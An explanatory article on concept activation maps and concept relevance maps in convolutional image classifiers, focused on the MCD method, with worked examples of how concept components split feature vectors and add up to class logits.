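# Concept relevance maps and concept activation maps in convolutional image classifiers

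## What is a concept inside a convolutional classifier, and how is it found?

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and scores every class on a fixed list, such as "police van" or "golden retriever". The network computes many layers of numbers between the pixels and the scores, and certain patterns in those numbers recur whenever a certain thing, such as a wheel, a patch of fur or a blue light, is in view. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain why trained models give the outputs they do, call such a pattern a concept. They can map a concept onto a photograph in two ways. A concept activation map shows where in the image the concept is present and how strongly. A concept relevance map shows how much the concept at each place in the image raises or lowers the score of one chosen class. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023)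 defined the two maps as a pair in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* and built both on the same method of finding concepts, also called MCD.

### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is high where the input matches the filter's pattern. The results for one filter form a new grid, called a channel. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and the next layer runs its own filters over all of them together. Many networks also set negative results to zero between layers, a step called ReLU. Further into the network, the grid gets coarser and each position in it depends on a larger patch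 of the image.

A layer's feature map is the stack of all its channels, though many authors use the term for a single channel's grid. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures the stack as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. A slice through the cube at one channel shows where that filter responded. A column at one grid position (x, y) contains every filter's response there and is called the feature vector φ_xy. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid for an image of the usual size, so one photograph yields 49 feature vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

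Two steps remain. Average pooling takes the mean of the feature vectors over all positions, which leaves one vector φ for the whole image. The final linear layer holds a class weight vector w and a constant b, the bias, for every class, and computes

logit = φ · w + b.

In a network with only two channels, whose pooled values are 3 and 1, a class with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 would have a logit of 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. A final softmax function turns the logits of all classes into probabilities.

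Averaging and weighting are both linear, so they can change places: weighting each φ_xy first and averaging afterwards gives the same logit. Every position thus has its own share in the score. This is also why most work on concept relevance looks at the last convolutional layer. A direction in that layer's feature space has the same effect on a class's logit at every position and in every image. In earlier layers, as Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, point out, the effect varies with the input, and one can only estimate an average. (Concept Relevance Propagation, or CRP, handles earlier layers by another route.)

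### Four definitions of a concept

Nobody designs the concepts in a trained network, so a researcher has to decide what to look for. Vielhaben and colleagues order the options by how much freedom each allows. All of them are linear structures in feature space, which has one axis per channel. This restriction is reasonable for the last layer, because the linear step that follows can only use linear structure.

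The most restrictive option equates a concept with a single channel. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this by comparing each channel with human labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The labels came from several merged image collections, and most were marked down to the pixel. For each channel, they marked the places where its response was in the top 0.5 per cent, and they counted the channel as a detector for a label if the marked and labelled areas overlapped by more than 4 per cent of their union. This threshold is low, but they found that changing it did not change how networks ranked. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier that they had trained on scenes, human raters agreed with an existing description of the channel for 194 of 256 channels, and accepted the automatic label for 71 per cent of those 194.

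Bau and colleagues then rotated this layer's feature space at random, so that each new axis mixed all 256 channels. A rotation loses no information, since the rest of the network can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Channels are therefore much better places to look for a concept than random directions. The experiment does not rule out that a direction found by searching would be better than a channel.

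A direction here is a weighted combination of channels, with one fixed weight for channel 12, another for channel 40, and so on. The next definition allows any set of directions at right angles to one another. Principal component analysis (PCA) produces such a set by finding the direction along which the feature vectors vary most, then repeatedly finding the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those already found. Vielhaben and colleagues associate this definition with ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, but it fits only the version of ICE that uses PCA. Zhang and colleagues compared PCA with k-means clustering and with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each feature vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or the weights. PCA reproduced the network's outputs best, followed closely by NMF,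 with k-means last. Based on experiments with people, Zhang and colleagues still recommend NMF, whose directions need not be at right angles. When Vielhaben and colleagues report a comparison with ICE, they are comparing MCD with PCA.

Under the third definition, a concept can be any direction, without having to be at right angles to other concepts. This allows for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, note tend to have directions that are far from perpendicular. Their method, TCAV, starts from a concept the user has in mind. The user collects images that show it, perhaps thirty pictures of stripes, along with some random images. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart by the numbers they produce in a hidden layer, and the direction perpendicular to its dividing boundary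 represents "striped".

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has chosen in advance. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that limit with ACE, which needs no concept labels. ACE cuts about fifty images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, resizes each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and groups segments with similar activations in a hidden layer. According to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), the centres of these groups serve as the concept directions. For the class "basketball", ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

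MCD takes the last and most general option, in which a concept is a linear subspace of any dimension: a line, a plane or something larger, always passing through the origin. Formally, concept l is the set of all mixtures of its basis vectors,

C^l = span(c^l_1, …, c^l_d),

where the dimension d may differ from concept to concept. The case for more than one dimension is that the same thing does not always look the same. Images of one face under changing light, or of one handwritten digit at different slants and thicknesses, are known to spread over a low-dimensional subspace, and a wheel seen from the side and a wheel half in shadow may well do likewise inside a network.

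Giving each concept more dimensions also keeps the list of concepts short. Vielhaben and colleagues counted how many concepts it takes to cover half of the squared length of the class weight vector, using a ResNet50 with an improved training procedure and ten classes of ImageNet (the standard collection of labelled photographs). On average, PCA needed 146.7 concepts, while MCD needed 4.8, with 44.2 dimensions each. A person therefore has far fewer concepts to look at with MCD, although together they fill more dimensions, roughly 210 against PCA's 147.

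### How MCD finds its concepts

The user first chooses a set of images, which can be from one class or, if the concepts should hold across classes, the whole training set. MCD runs the images through the network, splits the resulting feature maps into feature vectors and draws a random sample of these vectors.

Then it has to group the vectors, and the obvious tool, k-means, suits the job badly. K-means gathers points around centres. Two feature vectors that belong to the same concept may lie far apart, one short and one long, or at a wide angle within the same plane. They have the plane in common, not a neighbourhood. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, developed a method for data of just this shape. It rests on a simple fact about planes and their larger relatives: two vectors from a plane, if they point in different directions, are enough to build any third vector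 in it, whereas a mixture of vectors from elsewhere will generally need more ingredients. So the method looks, for each vector φ_i, for a recipe that builds it out of the other vectors in the sample,

φ_i = Φ r_i, with r_ii = 0,

where the columns of Φ are the sampled vectors, r_i lists the amounts, and the condition r_ii = 0 stops a vector from serving as its own recipe. Among all recipes that work it wants one with few ingredients, because those ingredients should come from the same subspace as φ_i. No efficient procedure is known for finding the shortest recipe in general. Elhamifar and Vidal instead minimise the sum of the absolute amounts, which computers can do efficiently and which tends to give short recipes too.

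The original algorithm copes with noise but is too slow for large samples, so Vielhaben and colleagues use a later variant, elastic net subspace clustering. It describes each vector as a combination of other vectors, and one setting trades using fewer vectors against robustness. They report that varying this setting between 5 and 50 made little difference. They also discard outliers, using the 75th percentile of the total size of a vector's coefficients as the cutoff, and fit the remaining vectors again.

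The recipes define a graph in which two vectors are strongly linked if either one has a large weight in the other's recipe. Spectral clustering, a standard technique, divides this graph into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The user can fix the number of groups beforehand or infer it from the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links.

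MCD turns each group of vectors from particular images into a concept that applies to any image. It runs PCA on the group, estimates how many dimensions the group occupies, and keeps that many leading components as the concept's basis. MCD can then compare the concept directly with a feature vector from an image outside the sample.

The orthogonal complement, C^⊥, contains every direction at right angles to all the concepts. MCD treats it as one more concept so that together the concepts account for the whole feature vector, but no recurring pattern defines it. The other concepts span roughly 210 of the 2,048 dimensions, which leaves about 1,840 for the complement.

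This procedure has no step that makes the concepts recognisable to people. Vielhaben and colleagues left one out on purpose, because requiring concepts to be familiar could make a model look more interpretable than it is. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues object that MCD's concepts can be hard to understand, and that its coarse-grid maps show blocks that need not follow the edges of anything in the image. Their version, HU-MCD, segments the images with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and runs each segment through the classifier with the rest of the image masked out. It keeps MCD's clustering and PCA.

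### Splitting a feature vector among concepts

With the concepts and the complement in hand, MCD writes every feature vector as a sum with one part for each:

φ = Σ φ^l, for l = 1, …, n + 1,

where n is the number of concepts, the last term belongs to the orthogonal complement, and φ^l, the concept component, lies entirely inside C^l. Finding the parts is a matter of solving linear equations: line up all the basis vectors and work out how much of each one φ contains.

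The component φ^l is the perpendicular projection of φ onto the subspace C^l only when the concepts are at right angles. For example, in a feature space with two channels, concept A might run along (1, 0) and concept B along (1, 1). The vector φ = (3, 1) can then be split between them in only one way, with (2, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. The perpendicular projections are (3, 0) and (2, 2), which do not add up to φ. If the search had found only A, A's component would have been (3, 0), with (0, 1) left for the complement. How much of a concept a feature vector contains therefore depends on which other concepts were found.

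The split must also be unique, or the amount of A in φ is undefined. To ensure this, Vielhaben and colleagues assume that the concept subspaces are pairwise disjoint, meaning that any two share only the origin, and they report that none of their experiments violated the assumption. With more than two concepts, however, pairwise disjointness does not guarantee a unique split. If a third concept, C, lies along (0, 1), any two of the three lines still meet only at the origin, but (3, 1) now has many splits. One is (2, 0) from A and (1, 1) from B, with nothing from C. Another is (3, 0) from A and (0, 1) from C, with nothing from B, so whether B is present depends on which split is used.

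Uniqueness requires the subspaces to be jointly independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2015) gives the same counterexample of three lines in a plane, and Elhamifar and Vidal draw it. *Exact Subspace Segmentation and Outlier Detection by Low-Rank Representation* (2011) gives a larger one, with eleven pairwise disjoint 20-dimensional subspaces in a 200-dimensional space. They cannot be independent because their dimensions add up to 220. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest handling overlaps by cutting out what two subspaces share and treating it as a separate concept. This would not help with the three lines, because any two of them meet only at the origin.

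The slip is probably harmless in practice. The subspaces have about 210 dimensions in total, in a space of 2,048, and generic subspaces are independent as long as their dimensions add up to no more than that of the space. Anyone who uses MCD with many more concepts, or on a layer with fewer channels, can check by computing the rank of the matrix of all basis vectors. If the rank equals the number of vectors, the split is unique.

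### Two questions and three similar names

The concept activation map shows whether and how strongly the concept is present at each position, measured by the length of the component φ^l_xy. The concept relevance map shows whether what is present there raises or lowers the logit of the class under study, and is given by the dot product of φ^l_xy with the class weight vector.

The first of these names sits uncomfortably close to two others, and one of them even shares its initials. A class activation map, usually shortened to CAM, belongs to a whole class and not to a concept. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer. At each position it weights the channels by their importance for the class and adds them up:

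M(x, y) = φ_xy · w.

A class activation map shows which parts of an image support a class, but it does not separate the concepts that provide that support. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Despite its name, a class activation map is more similar to a concept relevance map than to a concept activation map, because a concept relevance map also depends on the class weights and divides the class map among the concepts.

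A concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction that TCAV learns from labelled examples, not a map. Kim and colleagues use it to compute one number per image, which is how fast the logit rises when the whole layer moves slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which this number is positive. For convolutional networks, they first flatten the layer, so a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels becomes a list of 100,352 numbers. A CAV of that length has separate weights for every position, so it cannot be compared with a single feature vector to test whether the concept is present there. Later authors use the term more loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, call the directions from their factorisation non-negative concept activation vectors, and these have one entry per channel and can produce a map.

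## What does a concept activation map show?

MCD builds a concept activation map in three steps. After splitting the feature vector at each grid position into its concept components, it takes the length of the component that belongs to the chosen concept l,

|φ^l_xy|,

which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A component of (3, 4) has length 5. So do (5, 0) and (−3, −4), which means that the map gives the amount of a concept at a position and leaves out the direction inside the concept's subspace. If one axis of a "wheel" concept stood for sunlit wheels and another for wheels in shadow, both kinds would look alike on the map.

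In the second step, Vielhaben and colleagues divide these lengths by the length of the longest feature vector in the image, max_xy |φ_xy|. They use the whole vector, so every concept in the image has the same divisor. A value of 0.6 for wheels and 0.3 for blue lights therefore means that the wheel component is twice as long. Values can't be compared this way between images, because one very strong response anywhere in an image lowers the values in all of its maps. For example, a wheel component of length 5 has a value of 0.5 in a photograph whose longest feature vector has length 10, but 0.125 in one whose longest has length 40.

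Other methods choose the divisor differently. *ConEx* (2026) uses a fixed reference for each concept, taken from the centre of the examples that show it, so that maps can be compared across concepts and images. Zhang and colleagues rescale the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then highlight everything above 0.5. If each map is rescaled separately, every image gets a highlighted region, even one where the concept hardly appears. This matters less for Zhang and colleagues because they use the method to display prototypes chosen for their high concept scores.

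Even within one image, concepts with many dimensions have an advantage. In ResNet50's 2,048-dimensional feature space, a random vector of length 1 has a projection of length about 0.15 onto a 44-dimensional subspace and about 0.95 onto the orthogonal complement, which has roughly 1,840 dimensions. Real feature vectors are far from random, and in the photograph of a police van that Vielhaben and colleagues analyze, the complement is only slightly active. But the effect may well contribute to a difference they saw between clustering methods. With k-means, concepts had 74.7 dimensions on average instead of 44.2, and their maps were broad and hard to tell apart.

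The last step is bilinear upsampling, which enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Each pixel gets a weighted average of the four nearest grid values, with more weight on the closer ones. For a 7 by 7 grid and a 224 by 224 pixel image, upsampling computes 50,176 pixel values from 49 grid values and adds no information. Vielhaben and colleagues cover the image with a layer that is more transparent where the concept is stronger, and draw contour lines at 0.4 and 0.5.

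### Why no class enters

These steps use no class weight vector or logit, so for a given concept set, the map for "tyres" in a photograph is the same whether the question is why the network answered "police van" or why it did not answer "golden retriever". One concept in the police van example seems to stand for buildings. Its activation map shows where the building is, but not whether a building makes the answer "police van" more likely.

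The values also cannot be negative, because they are lengths. Zero means that the component is absent, and no value indicates that it is present but counts against the class.

The formula uses only feature vectors and a set of concepts, so it works at any convolutional layer. Earlier layers usually have finer grids, so their maps are more detailed, but their concepts tend to be simpler. Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in the first two convolutional layers of AlexNet, and more objects and parts in the last. The network does not need a classification head either, so, as Vielhaben and colleagues point out, the maps are available for self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels, before anyone has trained them to classify. Bau and colleagues had already examined single channels in such networks, including versions of AlexNet trained to solve puzzles,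 colour in pictures or predict the sound that goes with a video frame.

A concept activation map can still depend on the class if the class affects which concepts are used. In their main experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues set the number of concepts separately for each class, based on how much of the class's weight vector the concepts covered. Choosing a different class can therefore change the set of concepts, and with it the maps of the same photograph. To remove this dependence, a user can search for concepts in the whole training set and choose their number without using class weights, for instance from the eigenvalue gap.

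### How the other concepts change the map

Because the split of a feature vector depends on the whole concept set, so does each activation value, and the effect can be large. Suppose that concept A runs along (1, 0) and concept B along (0.866, 0.5). Both directions have length 1, and the angle between them is 30 degrees. At some position the feature vector is (0, 1), and MCD has to find amounts a and b such that

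a · (1, 0) + b · (0.866, 0.5) = (0, 1).

Only B has a nonzero second entry, so b = 2. This adds 1.73 to the first entry, which is 0 in the feature vector, so a must be −1.73. The components are (−1.73, 0) for A and (1.73, 1) for B, and the raw activation values are 1.73 and 2, respectively.

The feature vector has length 1, is perpendicular to A and is 60 degrees away from B, yet both concepts look strongly active. Without B in the set, A's value would be 0 and the whole vector would go to the orthogonal complement. Without A, B's value would be 0.5, a quarter of its value with A present.

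The inflation gets worse as the two directions get closer. If θ is the angle between the concepts, a feature vector of length 1 that lies in their plane and is perpendicular to A gets the values 1/tan θ for A and 1/sin θ for B. These are 0.58 and 1.15 at 60 degrees, and 5.67 and 5.76 at 10 degrees. The value for A is 0 only at 90 degrees, though one would expect 0 at any angle because the vector is perpendicular to A.

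MCD's concepts are usually some way from parallel. Vielhaben and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of concepts with a kind of average over all the angles between two subspaces, and found a mean of 1.19 radians, or 68 degrees (perpendicular subspaces would have 90). At 68 degrees the example gives 0.40 and 1.08, which is tolerable. But an average over dozens of angles can hide a small one. Two 44-dimensional concepts with 43 angles of 69 degrees and one of 10 degrees would still average 68, and some feature vectors could then have high values for both concepts. A component longer than the feature vector it came from is an easily checked warning sign, because other components must partly cancel it. This cancellation is also why normalised values can exceed 1.

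Vielhaben and colleagues also tried forcing the concepts to be perpendicular, which removes the cancellation. They added the concepts one at a time and rotated each new one until it was perpendicular to those already in the set. One concept then had a moderately broad map, and the others were almost blank. In a photograph of a golden retriever, the dog's head and fur fell under a single concept, whereas the unconstrained version separated them. Because related concepts overlap in feature space, the constraint leaves little for those added later.

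Another option is to project the feature vector onto each concept separately. Puścian (2026), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, does this for a model that handles both images and text, and uses the squared length of the projection as the activation. In the example, A gets 0 and B gets 0.25, however many other concepts are in the set. Puścian describes MCD as assuming perpendicular subspaces, which would make the two methods agree except for the squaring, but Vielhaben and colleagues don't assume this. When subspaces aren't perpendicular, separate projections can count shared content twice. A vector of length 1 halfway between A and B has a projection of 0.97 onto each, while MCD's split gives 0.52 to each. MCD's components always add up to the feature vector, which the concept relevance map will need, but none of them can be interpreted entirely on its own.

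### Other maps of where a concept is

Several other formulas produce maps of this kind, and some allow negative values. The simplest map, used by Bau and colleagues, is a single channel's grid. It has no negative values if the layer ends in a ReLU. Without a ReLU, a negative value means that the input under the filter gave a negative weighted sum, so the input was roughly the opposite of the filter's pattern. Bau and colleagues use all images together to set one threshold per channel for a strong response. Marked areas in different images have therefore all passed the same threshold, and many images have no marked area.

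ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, makes a map from coefficients. It approximates the table V of all feature vectors as

V = SP + U,

where the rows of P are the concept directions, S holds the amount of each direction in each feature vector, and U is what remains unexplained. Arranged on the grid, the amounts for one direction form that concept's map. With NMF, no amount can be negative. For the feature vector (0, 1) and the directions A and B from the earlier example, the best non-negative fit is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. This looks much more sensible than 1.73 and 2, but it leaves a remainder of length 0.87, so most of the vector has no explanation.

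With PCA, the amounts can be negative. PCA normally measures from the average feature vector, so a negative amount means that a position lies on the opposite side of the average from positions with positive amounts along that direction. Which side is positive is arbitrary, because reversing a direction's sign gives an equally valid PCA result. Zhang and colleagues assume that only positive values represent concepts in a network with ReLU, and regard directions that point to negative values as meaningless. MCD's formula would hide this problem because it drops the sign, turning an amount of −2 into a length of 2.

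A third kind of map weights the channels by a concept vector. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call theirs concept activation mapping, or CoAM. For a concept such as a grey leg, they learn a vector c from example images much as TCAV does, but from the pooled features, so that c has one entry per channel. They then apply it at each position before pooling:

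F(x, y) = (c · φ_xy) / d,

where d is the number of channels. Because c can have negative entries, so can the map. A negative value means that the feature vector at that position points away from the images with the concept and towards those without it. The value does not depend on the other concepts in the set, but it does depend on the images chosen for training. If grey legs mostly occur on birds with grey bodies, a vector that responds to the body will separate the training images too, and many of the maps that Aysel and colleagues inspected did spread over a large part of the bird.

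Some methods set negative values to zero. *ConEx* also weights channels by a concept vector and then applies a ReLU, and *CE-FAM* (2025) does the same with weights derived from the gradient of a concept's predicted score. On these maps, zero can mean either that a position is unrelated to the concept or that its activation points the opposite way. *CPG-PAD* (2026), a method for detecting attempts to fool biometric systems, instead shifts and scales each coefficient map to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A negative value then means only that a position is below the map's average. If a concept's coefficients at four positions were 6, 6, 6 and 2, the last would become negative even though the concept is present there.

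These negative values describe how a position relates to the concept, or to an average. They are not evidence against a class, because the maps are computed without class weights. A user who reads them that way has mistaken a concept activation map for a concept relevance map.

### Why a bright patch is not an outline

On a 7 by 7 grid over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart. The map's shape between them comes from interpolation, so its smooth edge does not measure the object's boundary. Suppose one position has a value of 0.8 and the next has 0.2. Bilinear upsampling puts the 0.5 contour halfway between them, even if the wheel ends ten pixels earlier or later. If the second value were 0.4, the contour would be three quarters of the way to the second position, again regardless of where the wheel ends.

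The value at a grid position also depends on much more than the 32 by 32 pixels around it. Its receptive field, the area that can affect it, is more than 400 pixels across at the end of ResNet50, which is wider than the image itself. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so most of this area has little effect. A bright cell therefore usually means that the pattern is nearby, but the pixels responsible may lie partly under a neighbouring cell, and the pattern may be much smaller than the cell.

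Careful upsampling can make the map show more accurately where in the image its values come from. Bau and colleagues place each grid value at the centre of its receptive field before interpolating, which avoids shifting the whole map to one side. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) spreads each value over the image as a bell-shaped blob that approximates the effective receptive field. The method was designed for class activation maps, but the reasoning applies to any map on a feature grid. The resulting map is no sharper than one made by bilinear upsampling, but it better reflects the area each value could have come from.

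HU-MCD, the version of MCD by Grobrügge and colleagues, produces maps with crisp edges because it measures the activation of whole image segments instead of grid positions and assigns each segment to the concept with the highest value. The edges come from the Segment Anything Model, not the classifier. Masking out a segment's surroundings also changes the measurement, so a wheel that the network recognises partly from the car above it could have a high activation on MCD's grid but a lower one as a separate segment.

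Getting finer detail from the classifier itself requires a backward pass through its layers. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses such a pass to locate concepts at the level of pixels. The pass does not have to involve a class. In a network for genetic sequences, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) starts it from a channel's own activation, so nothing after that channel affects the result.

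## What does a concept relevance map show?

MCD computes a concept relevance map from the same concept components as the activation map, but takes each component's dot product with the class weight vector instead of its length:

r^l_xy = φ^l_xy · w.

A component's relevance is its dot product with w, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The activation map uses only the component's length. For a given length, relevance is highest when the component points in the same direction as w, half as high at 60 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and negative beyond that. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret this alignment, roughly, as a sign of how typical the concept's particular appearance is of the class. That interpretation fits the angle better than the relevance value, because a long component at a moderate angle can have higher relevance than a short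 one that is perfectly aligned.

Relevances stay in the units of the logit. Dividing them by the length of the longest feature vector, as MCD does with activations, would stop them from adding up to the logit.

### How the relevances add up

Averaging a concept's relevance map over all grid positions gives one number for the image, the concept's local relevance r^l:

mean of r^l_xy = (mean of φ^l_xy) · w = φ^l · w = r^l.

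Here φ^l is the concept's component of the pooled feature vector φ. It equals the mean of the concept's components at the individual positions. Splitting a vector among concepts is linear, so splitting before or after averaging gives the same result.

The components of all the concepts and the orthogonal complement add up to φ, so their relevances add up to φ · w. With the bias, this is the logit:

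r^1 + r^2 + … + r^(n+1) + b = φ · w + b = logit.

This property is called completeness. The bias belongs to no concept and is the same for every image.

The relevances of all concepts also add up at each position (x, y), where their sum is φ_xy · w, the value of the class activation map. Vielhaben and colleagues divide by the number of positions in their formula for the class map but not in the one for the concept maps, so on a 7 by 7 grid the class map and the sum of the concept maps differ by a factor of 49. This doesn't change the pattern in the picture, but it matters when comparing values.

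Bilinear upsampling is also linear, so the maps still add up at every pixel of the enlarged image. However, upsampling can change a map's average. One common setting places the outermost grid values at the edges of the image, which gives the outer rows and columns about half the weight of the others. To recover the logit, it is best to average over the original grid.

### Both maps for one small image

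Suppose a layer has four channels and four grid positions. Concept 1 spans the first two channels, concept 2 is the third channel, and the fourth channel is the orthogonal complement. The class weight vector is w = (2, −1, 1, −0.5). The table gives the activations before normalisation.

| Position | Feature vector | Concept 1 activation | Concept 1 relevance | Concept 2 activation | Concept 2 relevance | Complement activation | Complement relevance | Class activation map |
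|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| C | (1, 2, 4, 0) | 2.24 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | (1, 1.25, 1, 1) | | 0.75 | | 1 | | −0.5 | 1.25 |

The pooled relevances of 0.75, 1 and −0.5 add up to 1.25, the logit without the bias. Computing that logit directly from the pooled feature vector gives the same result, 2 − 1.25 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.25.

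Positions A and B look identical on the activation map of concept 1 but have opposite signs on its relevance map, because the concept has two dimensions and the class weights one positively and the other negatively. At C, the concept is present, with an activation of 2.24, but its relevance is zero. Its component there is (1, 2) in the first two channels, so the first channel adds 2 to the score and the second subtracts 2. At D, the relevance is also zero, but because the concept is absent. The relevance map alone cannot distinguish C from D, but the activation map can.

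Pooling also hides differences between positions. Concept 1 has the largest effect at any single position, but its pooled relevance is smaller than concept 2's because its relevances of 6 at A and −3 at B partly cancel.

For a second class with weights (−1, 2, 1, 0.5), the activations stay the same, but the relevances of concept 1 become −3, 6, 3 and 0. B now supports the class and A counts against it. A photograph therefore has one activation map per concept but one relevance map for every pair of concept and class.

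If a concept has only one dimension, its component is always some amount of one fixed direction, so its relevance is that amount times a constant, the dot product of the direction with w. For Concept 2 in the table, the constant is 1. Zhang and colleagues had already used this product in ICE to compute a concept's contribution to an image's score, but they did not draw it as a map.

### Why only linear steps may follow the layer

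The relevances add up because everything after the layer is linear, apart from the constant bias. With even one ReLU after pooling, they might not. Suppose one concept contributes 2 to the input of a ReLU and another contributes −3. Separately, the concepts would give outputs of 2 and 0, which sum to 2, but together they give 0.

In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) separate two conditions for completeness. The concept components must rebuild the feature vector exactly, and the path from the components to the score must be affine, meaning linear plus a constant. MCD meets the first condition by including the orthogonal complement and the second by using the last layer.

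Under these conditions, several reasonable definitions of a concept's contribution turn out to be the same. Kůr and colleagues consider three:

- Insertion starts from an empty feature map and measures how much the score changes when the concept's component is added.
- Occlusion starts from the full feature map and measures how much the score changes when the component is removed.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the component by the slope of the score.

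For concept 2 in the table, insertion raises the score from b to b + 1, occlusion lowers it from b + 1.25 to b + 0.25, and the third calculation also gives 1. A relevance of 1 therefore means that deleting the concept's component from the feature map would lower the logit by 1. Deleting the corresponding object from the photograph is a different intervention, because it can also change the components of other concepts.

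Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) proved a related result in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. If the concepts come from the penultimate layer, the attribution methods gradient-times-input, occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE all get the best possible score on three standard tests of faithfulness. There is therefore little reason to prefer one of the four at that layer.

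The agreement ends when a non-linear step separates the concepts from the score. Kůr and colleagues tested this on a ResNet50 with a non-linear decoder, a small network that rebuilds the feature vectors from 50 concepts. They compared the score computed from the rebuilt features with the sum of the concepts' contributions. At the last convolutional layer, the typical (root-mean-square) gap was 3.49 for insertion, 4.20 for occlusion and 0.06 for gradient-times-input. With linear or affine decoders, the gap was zero except for rounding errors.

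Softmax is also non-linear, so relevances explain the logit, not the probability. Suppose two concepts each have a relevance of 5, the bias is zero and the only rival class has a logit of 0. The probability of the class is then 0.99995. Removing either concept only lowers it to 0.993, so neither seems to matter, although removing both would lower it to 0.5. But each concept accounts for half of the logit.

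Many classifiers meet the condition at their last convolutional layer, including ResNets and Inception-based networks. The Swin transformer is not a convolutional network, but it also meets the condition because it averages its feature vectors before a linear layer. VGG16 does not meet it, because it has fully connected layers with ReLUs after its last convolutional layer. Grobrügge and colleagues list the same restriction as a limitation of HU-MCD. For other layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the network with a linear approximation, but the sum would then hold only approximately.

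HU-MCD runs each segment of the image through the network separately. The relevances of the concepts in a segment add up to the network's logit for that segment alone. The average of these logits may differ from the logit for the whole image, which the network computes from all the segments together.

### What an exact sum leaves open

Completeness does not show that the concepts are well chosen, because any set of independent subspaces, even a random one, gives relevances that add up to the logit once the complement is included. In the worked example, treating the first two channels as separate concepts would give pooled relevances of 2 and −1.25 instead of a joint 0.75, and the total would still be 1.25.

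Strongly overlapping concepts can have large relevances even when the feature vector contributes nothing to the logit. In the earlier example of two concepts 30 degrees apart, the feature vector (0, 1) had the components (−1.73, 0) and (1.73, 1). For a class with weights (1, 0), the two concepts have relevances of −1.73 and 1.73, which sum to zero.

The choice of concepts also changed the explanations of real photographs. Vielhaben and colleagues compared several ways of finding concepts for one picture of a golden retriever. With standard MCD, four of the five concepts had notable relevance, and with k-means, the relevance was spread over all three concepts. With either method that forces concepts to be perpendicular, only one concept contributed notably. All these explanations were complete, but the last two showed little more than an ordinary class activation map.

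### The police van

Vielhaben and colleagues' main example is a photograph from the "police van" class, which they explain with five concepts and the complement. The network is ResNet50v2, their name for the ResNet50 with the improved training procedure. Judging by prototypes, they describe the concepts as windows and livery, livery, blue lights, building and tyres, and the complement as mainly background. The names are people's guesses from example images, and the calculation does not depend on them.

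The first two concepts contributed by far the most to the logit. The other three also contributed positively, so the building made "police van" more likely. A user who wants the network to recognise the vehicle by its own features might therefore check whether it relies on the background in other photographs.

The complement was the only part with a negative contribution, and its weak activation did not indicate this. But the negative value is hard to interpret in terms of the photograph because no recurring visual pattern defines the complement.

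### How much of a class the concepts cover

Local relevance is about one image. To measure a concept's importance for a class in general, MCD splits the class weight vector in the same way as a feature vector:

w = w^1 + w^2 + … + w^n + w^⊥,

where w^⊥ is the part in the orthogonal complement. The global relevance of concept l is |w^l| / |w|, the length of its part relative to the whole. Once the concepts are fixed, no image enters this calculation. Global relevance is never negative, and it can be high for a concept that rarely appears.

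The completeness score η measures how much of the weight vector the concepts cover together:

η = 1 − |w^⊥|² / |w|².

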